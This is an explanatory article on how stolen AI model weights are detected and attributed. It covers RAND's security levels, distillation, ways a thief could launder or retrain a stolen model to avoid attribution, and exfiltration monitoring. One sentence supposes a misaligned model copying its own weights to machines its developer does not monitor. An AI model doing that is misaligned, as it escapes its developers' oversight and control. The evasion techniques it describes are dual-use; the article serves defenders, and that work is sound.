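# Detecting and attributing stolen AI models

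## What counts as stealing an AI model, and what there is to detect

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of computer files containing a very long list of numbers and a comparatively short program that uses those numbers to turn a question into an answer. Anyone with both and enough computing power can run the model. The leading American developers mostly keep the numbers on their own servers and sell access to the answers. Stealing a model, in the narrow sense, means taking the numbers without the developer's permission.

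Security teams look for theft by watching the developer's own systems for signs of copying, while machine-learning researchers test whether a model that some company has released or sells is derived from somebody else's. Attribution can mean identifying the original model that the suspect model comes from (model attribution) or the person, organisation or state that took the original (theft attribution).

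### Weights, training and copying

A model's *weights* are the numbers it uses to compute its output. When a user types a question, the model converts the text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights through many layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A frontier model, one at or near the best capability of its time, can have a trillion weights, which take up two terabytes at two bytes each.

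Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Developers begin with random numbers, a step they call random initialisation, and at that point the model produces gibberish. Training then runs the model on text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and nudges every weight in the direction that makes the error smaller. Writing $w$ for the whole list of weights, $L(w)$ for the error and $\eta$ for a small step size, one step of training is

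$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

where $\nabla L(w_t)$ gives, for every weight, how steeply the error rises when that weight increases. A training run repeats this a great many times, on different text each time.

For tracing a model, the random start is the useful part. Two runs on the same data can produce equally good models whose weights look nothing alike, because a model's behaviour does not pin down its weights. Take a layer of 1,000 internal units, put the units in a different order, carry their connections along, and the model gives exactly the same answers from a rearranged list of numbers. That one layer allows 1,000! orderings, a number with 2,568 digits, and the starting numbers largely decide which arrangement a run ends up in. So if two models' weights agree position by position, they almost certainly share a history. (The exception is a rerun with the same random numbers,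 data and code, which normally only the developer could arrange.)

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to give it a speciality or a different manner. It starts from the finished weights instead of random ones and typically changes each of them only slightly. Many methods for recognising altered copies depend on the new weights staying close to the originals.

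A copied file holds exactly the same numbers as the original, which stays where it was, so the developer's service keeps running and customers notice nothing. Yet the copy is worth nearly as much as the original cost. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing a thousand tokens costs less than half a cent once the weights exist. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND study's lead author adds that a thief who runs the model privately escapes the developer's monitoring and can fine-tune away whatever restraints the developer trained into it.

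### Weights, capability and know-how

People use "stealing a model" for at least three different acts, and it is useful to distinguish them because the evidence for each is very different.

Theft of the weights gives the thief the model itself. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classes the unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights (their removal from the developer's control) as a critical safety incident, whether or not harm follows. The developer can look for signs that someone read the files and moved a very large amount of data, and RAND counts the size of frontier models as a help to defenders. A stolen copy can also be identified by comparing its weights with the original's, because billions of numbers will agree that would not be expected to agree if the models were unrelated. No other kind of AI theft leaves evidence this strong, but the comparison requires the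 suspect's weights, and someone holding them secretly will not hand them over.

A competitor can also copy what a model does without touching its files. In *distillation*, the competitor sends the model a large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory from three US security agencies, accepts the technique as legitimate in AI research but accuses the companies it names of breaking the American developers' terms of use. Distillation leaves evidence in accounts, payments and millions of logged requests, and the new model may also pick up the original's habits of answering. The two models' weights won't match, because the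 new model was trained from a different starting point. Similar habits are weaker evidence of copying than matching weights, because the web contains a lot of AI-written text and a newer model may have picked up the habits from it by accident.

Know-how can also be stolen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems materially better. It cites evidence that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. That is a factor of $2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$ a year, so a developer two years ahead in technique needs roughly an eighth of the computing power for the same performance. An insight of this kind may fit into a few sentences, and it can leak through a conversation or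 a glimpse of a screen. A rival that suddenly trains more efficiently may have stolen the insight, hired someone who knew it, or worked it out alone, and its model would look much the same in each case. Any evidence of theft will usually be in messages, documents and people's movements. In a reported case from 2023, described in the attacksurfaceai newsletter's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology.

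A thief can combine these acts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques behind it. A thief with the weights can also distil from the stolen copy in private. This is close to the worst case for tracing, because it would send no traffic to the developer and would produce a new model whose weights don't match the original's.

Stealing *access* to a model is a lesser theft than any of these. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen credentials to run models, sometimes costing the victim more than $100,000 in a day. Once the victim gets the bill and cancels the credentials, the criminals are left without a model. Unauthorised use can still go unnoticed for a while. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million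 contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had reached one of its most capable models through a path that stayed open for several weeks, though nobody took the weights.

### RAND's map of the threat

RAND's 2024 study was the first systematic public account of how an attacker might obtain a frontier model's weights, and people in the field still use its vocabulary. The team interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack vectors (ways to reach the weights) in nine categories. They included a vector if they found a real-world use of it. If they found none, they still included it if several experts vouched for unpublished cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was nascent but likely. The vectors range from unpatched software and guessed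 passwords through bribery, planted job candidates and compromised suppliers to armed break-ins and military takeover. The list also includes distillation, because the study covered "mimicry" of the weights as well as copying.

The experts then helped score each route from 1 to 5 for attackers at five levels of capability. Each score reflects roughly how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the odds against any particular AI developer, which may have much better defences but may also face the same attacker many times. Eight of the routes scored 1 for all attackers below the level of leading state-backed hackers and higher for the rest, so a company that plans only for criminals could miss all eight.

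RAND used this to build five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop. The table lists some of the monitoring measures RAND adds at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Monitoring and control added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Logs of all sensitive interactions; tracking of copies of the weights across the network |
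| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Automated anomaly detection; decoy systems; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; hardware protection for the logs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation of stored weights; supervised access for everyone |

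RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the bottom two levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would withstand any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously slow a top-priority state operation.

RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should be able to read the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation in favour of small numbers. If 50 employees have full access and the company is 98% confident that each won't leak the weights, the chance that none of them does is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds. At 99.9% confidence in each, it drops to about 5%. These percentages are illustrative, not measured, and the calculation assumes that employees act independently. The result depends heavily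 on a figure that no company knows, but it explains why the experts were so worried about insiders. Theft by an employee with approved access also leaves ambiguous evidence, since the log shows someone opening a file they were allowed to open.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to know-how in 2026, with 44 attack vectors and a parallel set of five levels. The experts they consulted rated recruiting insiders, exploiting careless talk and similar human methods as highly feasible for attackers of every grade, including amateurs. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that few people know the whole of a method. This would also help investigators, because few people could have leaked the whole method.

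### Whose model is this, and who took it?

In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted the files publicly online. RAND cites this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Model attribution, or identifying the files as LLaMA, was trivial because Meta and every approved researcher had the same files and could compare them. Theft attribution, or identifying who leaked them, made no public progress. The files couldn't reveal which recipient was responsible because every recipient had received identical copies.

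RAND also cites a leak from the French company Mistral, which its chief executive confirmed in January 2024. He blamed an employee of an early-access customer but did not name the person. So attribution can come in degrees, and may trace a leak to a customer's employee without identifying which one.

Investigators can also identify a culprit without knowing exactly what was stolen. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and used a software supplier's updates to put hidden entry points into 18,000 organisations. Investigators attributed it to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. They could tell which networks the group had entered and that it had copied a great deal, but they still don't fully know what it took. If one of those networks had held an AI model, attributing the hack to Russia would not have shown that the model had been stolen.

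The two questions call for largely different evidence. Model attribution is mostly statistical, with investigators estimating how likely such a close match would be if the models were unrelated. Theft attribution relies on logs, malware, payments, informants and intercepted messages. A perfect match shows that a company has the stolen model, but the company might have stolen it, bought it from the thief, or downloaded it in good faith from someone who had renamed it.

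### What is on the public record

As of early December 2026, no government, court or developer has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model.

The record contains leaks like LLaMA's, insider cases such as the US prosecution of former Google engineer Linwei Ding over documents about chips and data centres, and distillation on a very large scale. NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of such distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than government direction. The advisory's executive summary describes requests and accounts, and contains no allegation of stolen weights.

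The absence of a confirmed case is probably only weak evidence that no model has been stolen. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. The SolarWinds attackers were inside their targets for about 14 months before anyone caught them. A developer that discovered a theft would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government might not want to reveal how it found out. One small piece of evidence against theft is that Chinese companies have gone to considerable trouble and expense to query American models through proxies, which would be odd if they already had the weights. But a state that had stolen the weights might well not share them with its companies, so this is better evidence about the companies than about the state.

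The defences don't offer much reassurance either. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, the level meant to protect against criminals and insiders. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had already said in its August risk report that its safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that can exploit previously unknown software flaws, and that no other frontier developer meets that standard either.

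## What a thief can do with a stolen model: keep it secret, wait, or release it

RAND lists only two requirements for using a stolen model, which are enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of layers and operations that specifies how a program uses each weight. Running one copy is cheap by a government's standards. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August as an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI news site. Three data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each would hold it. A trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight would need 25 such chips, or seven if the thief rounded each weight to half a byte, before counting working memory. Serving millions of customers takes many thousands of chips, so a thief with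 only one server could not offer the model on that scale.

### What the files reveal

A thief who gets the weights without any documentation can work out much of the architecture. A participant in the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that a weight file lists every array of numbers with its size, and usually with a helpful name. For example, an array with 150,000 rows and 8,000 columns is probably the vocabulary, with one row for each token. A set of arrays that recurs 90 times suggests 90 layers. The file may not specify the simple formulas the model applies between multiplications, but a thief could try the standard ones and see which produce sensible text.

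Another participant guessed that the reconstruction could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many unusual ideas the developer had built in. The range is so wide mostly because nobody knows. Even Gemma, a Google model, took outsiders a fair amount of work to run properly, though they had a paper describing it and a faulty program to start from. The difficulty may not matter much in practice, because a thief who can reach the weights can very likely take some of the code too.

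The stolen files are much less useful for building the next model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post listing thieves' possible motives, Dave Banerjee expects the weights to reveal the architecture and little else of use to researchers. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief could question the model about them. A commenter replied that the architecture is itself informative and that a thief might recover some of the training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a weight file, which can be used immediately without further research, and a training method, which its new owner can apply to successive generations of models. Someone who steals only the weights therefore has a product that starts to become outdated immediately.

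### Using the model in secret

A state that steals a frontier model might never show it to anyone. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, predicts that China will use stolen American models to write malware that evades detection, find flaws in software that its makers don't know about, and speed up its own AI research. It notes that the Chinese military already uses American models that are free to download.

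A thief who runs a stolen model privately can hide its questions from the developer and keep the developer from cutting off access. A subscription would be far easier to get than the weights, but a subscriber's questions pass through the developer's servers. A hacking unit with a subscription would reveal to an American company which networks it wanted to enter, and the company could refuse to help or close the account.

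A thief could use a free model instead, so a stolen model is worth only what it adds to the free ones. That may be less than it seems. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee (2026) had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques.

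Hacking with a stolen model needs modest computing power, perhaps a few servers for a handful of operations at a time. Automated AI research needs far more, because the thief must run many copies of the model and the experiments they propose. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese laboratory with a stolen research model would still have fewer chips than American laboratories for testing the model's ideas.

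Outsiders would see almost nothing of a stolen model used in secret. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwan's government in July. Over four days, a system of up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security firm that analysed the attack, could not determine which model the agents ran on. Nothing suggests that it was stolen, but if investigators can study an attack in that much detail without identifying the model, they would probably miss a stolen one. Military planning or intelligence analysis would leave even less evidence, since there would be no victim with logs.

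Banerjee also lists a case with no human thief, in which a misaligned model copies its own weights to machines its developer doesn't monitor. The model would still need chips to run on, and renting or hijacking them could leave additional traces.

### Selling a copy

Banerjee suggests that another state might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, but doubts the weights would be worth that much when free models are only months behind. The seller needs almost no computing power. The most likely buyers are states that have chips but no leading AI company.

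It is hard for a thief to sell exclusive access to a stolen model, because the thief keeps a copy and can sell it again. Selling is also risky for the thief, because each buyer becomes a witness and might resell the model, publish it or let a foreign intelligence service find it. A sale leaves a record of messages and a payment, which can help investigators identify the thief even if they never see the weights.

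### Serving it under another name

A company could rename the stolen model and charge for its answers through a website. Banerjee argues that this wouldn't be profitable, using the example of Russia, which lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows an exception for a model that isn't yet available to the public and is unusually good value for money, but assumes that the original developer would respond by releasing its best model and winning on cost.

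The argument is persuasive in Russia's case but weaker for a cloud company that already has chips and customers. A developer has to charge enough to help cover training, whereas the thief pays only to run the model. Some companies already sell access to open-weight models they didn't train, so customers are evidently willing to buy from a company other than the model's developer.

Open-weight models threaten the thief's profit margin more than OpenAI's economies of scale do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that one open-weight model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a broad capability index, at 30% of the price. A thief selling access to a model like Fable 5 would have to charge less than Anthropic, and only customers who cared about the two-point difference would pay more than the open-weight hosts charge.

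Banerjee's assumption about the developer's response is also doubtful. This spring, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too capable at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected defenders. If someone had stolen the model and sold access, Anthropic could have competed only by lifting that restriction.

Banerjee is probably right about most states but too pessimistic about an established provider, which might earn substantial fees for a few months. It might also want to attract investors or collect users' conversations to train on. Selling access risks exposure, because anyone, including the victim, can buy it and compare the service's answers with the original model's. The provider can reduce this risk by rewording answers, blocking suspicious accounts or mixing in other models, though customers may notice if the product gets worse.

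### Publishing altered weights

Publishing the weights costs almost nothing and can't be undone. Banerjee can imagine activists doing it because they believe AI should be free, but thinks states would avoid it because public knowledge of the theft would harm them diplomatically. A company might publish a stolen model as its own work, to build a reputation or take customers from the developer. Releasing the model exposes the thief more than any other option, because anyone can download the file and examine it for years, using tests developed after the release.

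A thief who plans to release a stolen model therefore has a reason to alter it first. *AttnDiff* (2026) uses the term "model laundering" for changing a stolen model's weights or architecture to avoid attribution while keeping the model useful. The main alterations are also routine engineering, so finding them in a model doesn't prove that someone was trying to hide a theft.

| Alteration | Effect on the weights | What stays recognisable |
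|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Most numbers shift slightly | The overall pattern of the weights; style of answering may change a great deal |
| Pruning (removing less important weights) | Some numbers become zero | The numbers that remain |
| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) | Every number moves to a nearby rounded value | The overall pattern, and most answers |
| Merging with another model | Each number becomes a blend of two | A diluted pattern from each parent |
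| Reordering or rescaling internal units | Numbers move or change size in ways that cancel out | Every answer; the weights match again once an examiner allows for the rearrangement |
| Distillation into a new model | A fresh set of numbers | Some habits of answering |

Any of these defeats the simplest check, which compares a short code computed from each whole file. Changing a single weight changes the code. Comparing the weights themselves is much harder to defeat, though how much harder depends on the test.

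In its simplest form, merging takes a weighted average of two models,

$$w_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\, w_{\text{stolen}} + (1-\alpha)\, w_{\text{other}}$$

so at $\alpha = 0.3$ the stolen model contributes three tenths of each number. This usually works only if the two models share an ancestor. Models from separate random starts keep their abilities in different arrangements, and averaging them tends to produce nonsense. Someone who has stolen a closed frontier model will find no public relatives to merge it with, and would have to make some by fine-tuning copies.

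Merging is a bigger problem once a leaked model has spread, because people can then hold part of a stolen model without knowing it. In *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user asked whether an image model contained a leaked model from the company NovelAI. The image model's creator replied that the leaked model wasn't the base but might have come in through a merge, and that they had forgotten which models they had used.

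Changes large enough to hide a model's origin can also damage the model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) considers an attacker who can fine-tune a model through several generations to obscure its descent, but who has neither the original training data nor the training settings. Such a thief would have to repair any damage with other data, and may not notice the loss of an ability they didn't test.

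### Training a new model on the stolen one

A more thorough approach is to keep the stolen model private and train another on its answers. The Cipher Brief calls this "take and transfer" and warns that it would help Chinese companies get around American limits on chip exports, because the new model can be smaller and cheaper to run. The Chinese company DeepSeek has already given smaller models reasoning ability by training them on answers from its own R1 model.

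A standard rule of thumb gives the computing power needed. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token it generates, and training takes about six per weight for each token. If the stolen model uses $N_t$ weights per token, the new one has $N_s$, and the training text is $D$ tokens long, the total is roughly

$$C \approx 2N_tD + 6N_sD$$

With $N_t$ at 50 billion, $N_s$ at 30 billion and $D$ at 100 billion, that comes to $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or about eight days on 100 chips that each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so a few weeks may be more realistic. Either way, a small company could afford it. The estimate assumes that the new model starts from an existing open-weight one, since training from scratch takes far more text.

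That starting point also gives the thief an innocent explanation. Comparing weights would trace the new model to the open-weight model it was built on, which the company could lawfully use and might openly credit. If the thief started from fresh weights instead, *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) would class the new model as unrelated to the stolen one, even if it imitated the stolen model's answers perfectly. The new model loses some of the original's ability, but this is probably the best use of a stolen model for a company that wants a product to sell.

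### What waiting costs

A little-known company that released a model equal to the world's best would attract questions. If it waited until others had caught up, the model would look ordinary, but the lead that makes a release suspicious also makes it valuable. Suppose the stolen model is $g$ days ahead of the best open-weight model. After $t$ days of waiting, the lead is about $g - t$. When it reaches zero, the release would surprise nobody, but customers could get an equally good model for free.

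Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures $g$ by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on one capability index to when the open-weight model's files became public. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, the gap was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

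Imagine that someone had stolen Claude Fable 5.1, which set the score Kimi later matched, on the day it became available at the start of September. The thief would have had 64 days before anyone could download an equally good model. If a buyer would have paid $100 million at the start and the value fell in a straight line, each day of waiting would have cost about $1.6 million. (The price is Banerjee's guess, and real value would fall in steps as rival models came out.)

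The window for hacking is longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for a closed model from March, 162 and 165 for two from April, and 171 for the current leaders. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for well over a month when that estimate was made, so the gap on release day was nearer five months. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a similar gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

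Even so, a thief who wants to hack has good reason not to wait. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A thief with the same model would have been looking for many of the same flaws, and each repair would have left one fewer to exploit.

A thief can use the model secretly from the first day and decide later whether to release it, though by then there may be little reason to. A state would gain almost nothing by publishing an ageing model and would give investigators permanent evidence. Waiting makes most sense for a company already close to the best open-weight developers, which could pass off a lead of a few weeks as its own progress. The delay alone wouldn't reveal the theft, because honest developers also hold models back. For example, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing the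 weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more safety work.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these gaps start from the day a closed model became publicly available. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who takes a model three months before its release has a lead of those three months plus the usual lag. If the developer never releases the model, there is no fixed date by which others will have seen anything comparable.

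Unreleased models may also be the most useful to steal. Banerjee imagines OpenAI internally using a future model that makes its AI research five times as fast. A rival that stole the model and got the full benefit would do 20 months of research in four months. The fivefold figure is illustrative, and a rival without enough chips for experiments would gain less. Still, the example shows why a state might risk an operation to steal a model that would be nearly worthless to it a year later.

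The theft of an unreleased model is harder for outsiders to recognise. They can't inspect the weights of a released closed model such as Claude Fable 5.2, but they can ask it and a suspect model the same questions and compare the answers. If the stolen model is unreleased, they have no answers to compare and may not know it exists. Only the developer can make that comparison, and it has to think to do so. A careful developer would check every notable new open-weight model against its private ones, including abandoned experiments and half-trained versions, since a thief could take one of those and finish the training.

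A developer that finds a match has to convince others without publishing the weights it is trying to protect, perhaps by letting a neutral examiner see both models. The examiner would also need to establish which came first. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same whichever model is treated as the original, so a thief who published first could accuse the developer of copying. The developer's best evidence is its training history, including the random numbers the model started from, the data, and the versions saved along the way. A thief who took only the finished weights has none of these, and would struggle to fake a training run that ends in exactly those weights.

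## Signs of theft inside the developer's own systems

A thief who takes a model's weights over a network has to move a very large file out of a data centre that the developer or its cloud provider controls. The security team has the best chance of stopping the theft if it notices while the file is still moving. The team can monitor how much data leaves, who opens the weight files and which accounts they use. It can also plant decoys and monitor what employees do and which devices they plug in.

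### Moving 3.6 terabytes

Take a model with 1.8 trillion weights, a widely reported but unconfirmed figure for GPT-4. At 16 bits per weight, the file contains

$$1.8 \times 10^{12} \times 16 = 2.88 \times 10^{13} \text{ bits}$$

or 3.6 terabytes. A connection carrying 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take 8 hours to send it. At 10 megabits per second, a slow home connection, it would take 33 days. A stolen customer database of five gigabytes would be out in about an hour at the slower speed.

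Each extra day gives the security team another chance to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model a thief who has already broken into a server that answers customers' questions and has to send the weights out over its network connection. They assume that the team has the same chance $p$ of detecting the thief each day. The thief then gets through $T$ days unnoticed with probability $(1-p)^T$, so the chance of detection is

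$$1-(1-p)^T$$

Over 33 days, that comes to 3.2% if $p$ is 0.1% and 82% if $p$ is 5%. Both values of $p$ are illustrative. The table applies them to other speeds.

| Speed | Time to send 3.6 terabytes | Chance of detection, $p$ = 0.1% | Chance of detection, $p$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 8 hours | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| 100 megabits per second | 3.3 days | 0.3% | 16% |
| 10 megabits per second | 33 days | 3.2% | 82% |
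| 1 megabit per second | 333 days | 28% | Over 99.9% |

The top row is hard to believe because fast transfers are much easier to spot than slow ones, so $p$ should rise with speed. If the risk at each moment rose in exact proportion, speed would make no difference. A transfer 100 times as fast would run 100 times the risk for a hundredth of the time, and the 82% would not change. Many alarms, however, go off only above a set rate, so they catch fast transfers and may never catch slow ones. A hard limit on outgoing speed complements such an alarm because it keeps the thief in the system for weeks, during which someone may discover the break-in itself.

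A constant $p$ also treats each day as a fresh draw. But a tool that misses a transfer on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitoring covers the thief's route at all, with a daily detection rate of 10% if it does and zero if it doesn't. The chance on the first day is still 5%, but the chance over 33 days is

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.9^{33}) \approx 48\%$$

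and it can never exceed 50%, however long the transfer takes. A developer in this position would gain more from finding the uncovered routes than from making its existing alarms more sensitive.

Size protects some models much less than others. The smallest practical version of GLM-5.3, at 217 gigabytes, would take only two days to transfer at 10 megabits per second. Brown and colleagues found that compression can greatly shorten a transfer, so a developer shouldn't rely on times calculated from the full size of its files.

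### Limits on outgoing data

An AI service's text answers are tiny compared with the model's weights. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt to limit the servers' uploads to roughly what customers need. In their text-only scenario, each user receives 5,000 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes, so a million users would receive 30 gigabytes a day. If the developer capped the whole service at that amount, sending out 3.6 terabytes of weights would take 120 days, even if the thief used the entire allowance and customers got no answers.

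The same cap would be nearly useless for a service with 100 million users, since their answers add up to three terabytes a day. A large developer would need separate caps on small groups of servers. It would also have to allow much more traffic for images, voice and video.

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. It explained that such limits are useful because the weights are so large, and said it expected to lower them until it would be very difficult to steal the weights without being detected first. The announcement gave no figures for the limits, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how long a theft would take.

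Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and a pocket-sized drive can hold 3.6 terabytes. Brown and colleagues exclude this kind of insider from their threat model, so a developer has to deal with the risk separately, by disabling ports, controlling access to rooms and searching for unauthorised devices.

### Weight files, accounts and decoys

Inside the data centre, the size of a transfer is much less useful for detecting theft. Servers must load a model's weights before they can answer anything, so terabytes routinely move between storage and servers. The security team has to consider whether a particular account had a reason to copy that file to that machine. For example, an automated account that exists to start servers has no reason to log in from a laptop. Weights on a machine with no job that uses them also need an explanation.

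Stolen credentials make this harder, because the log records the employee whose password the thief used. The team then has to rely on context, such as a login from a new country or an engineer reading files that nobody else in the same job reads. Anthropic's 2025 announcement also described requiring a second person to approve access to weights. A thief with one stolen password would need to fool or recruit someone else, and the request would leave a record of who asked and who agreed.

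Most unusual behaviour is innocent. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees and an alarm that wrongly flags one in a thousand of them each day. That produces two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If there is one thief that year and the alarm is certain to flag them, only one alert in 731 is genuine. An investigator who has cleared 400 people in a row may check the next one less carefully. Making the alarm less sensitive would reduce the workload, but it would also miss more thieves.

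Decoys produce far fewer false alarms. The security team might store a file that looks like the weights of an unreleased model, give it a plausible name, and make sure that nobody's work requires it. It could also leave a fake password where only an intruder is likely to find it. Opening the file or trying the password is suspicious, and this should happen rarely enough that the team can investigate every case thoroughly.

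Decoys work best against outsiders who have to search the network for the weights. An employee who already knows where the real files are may never open a decoy. Backup software and security scanners may open one, so the team has to exclude them from the alerts without creating an exemption that a thief could use.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Traffic monitoring does not help detect someone recording a meeting. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Justice Department press release *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says it was installed around 28 September. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings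 with governments, so the recorder might have captured valuable know-how, though not a model's weights.

*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the evidence in the criminal complaint. The conference room had no camera when someone placed the recorder there. Cameras elsewhere had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which according to the FBI filmed him going in and checking behind the television. OpenAI said that it also used its own models to study the device and trace it to an employee.

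This happened on 5 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The complaint alleges that he left a bag in a different room that day, and that security staff found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder inside. It also alleges that he had used a productivity tool to inquire repeatedly about OpenAI's meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* adds an allegation that he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card.

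The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. OpenAI fired him. In a statement that Tucker quotes, the company said it had no indications "at this time" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have had more trouble establishing whom he might have been working for. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that they cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family when they argued against bail in October. According to The Jerusalem Post, they also said the Saudi government had booked him a one-way flight to Riyadh for 12 October. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bond. The judge, Alex Tse, compared the offer to a blank cheque and ordered him held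 as a flight risk.

On 24 November Tse changed course and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they asked the court on 25 November to revoke his release, and that a hearing was due on 3 December. No court has convicted Alfozan, and the charge doesn't require prosecutors to show that he worked for anyone.

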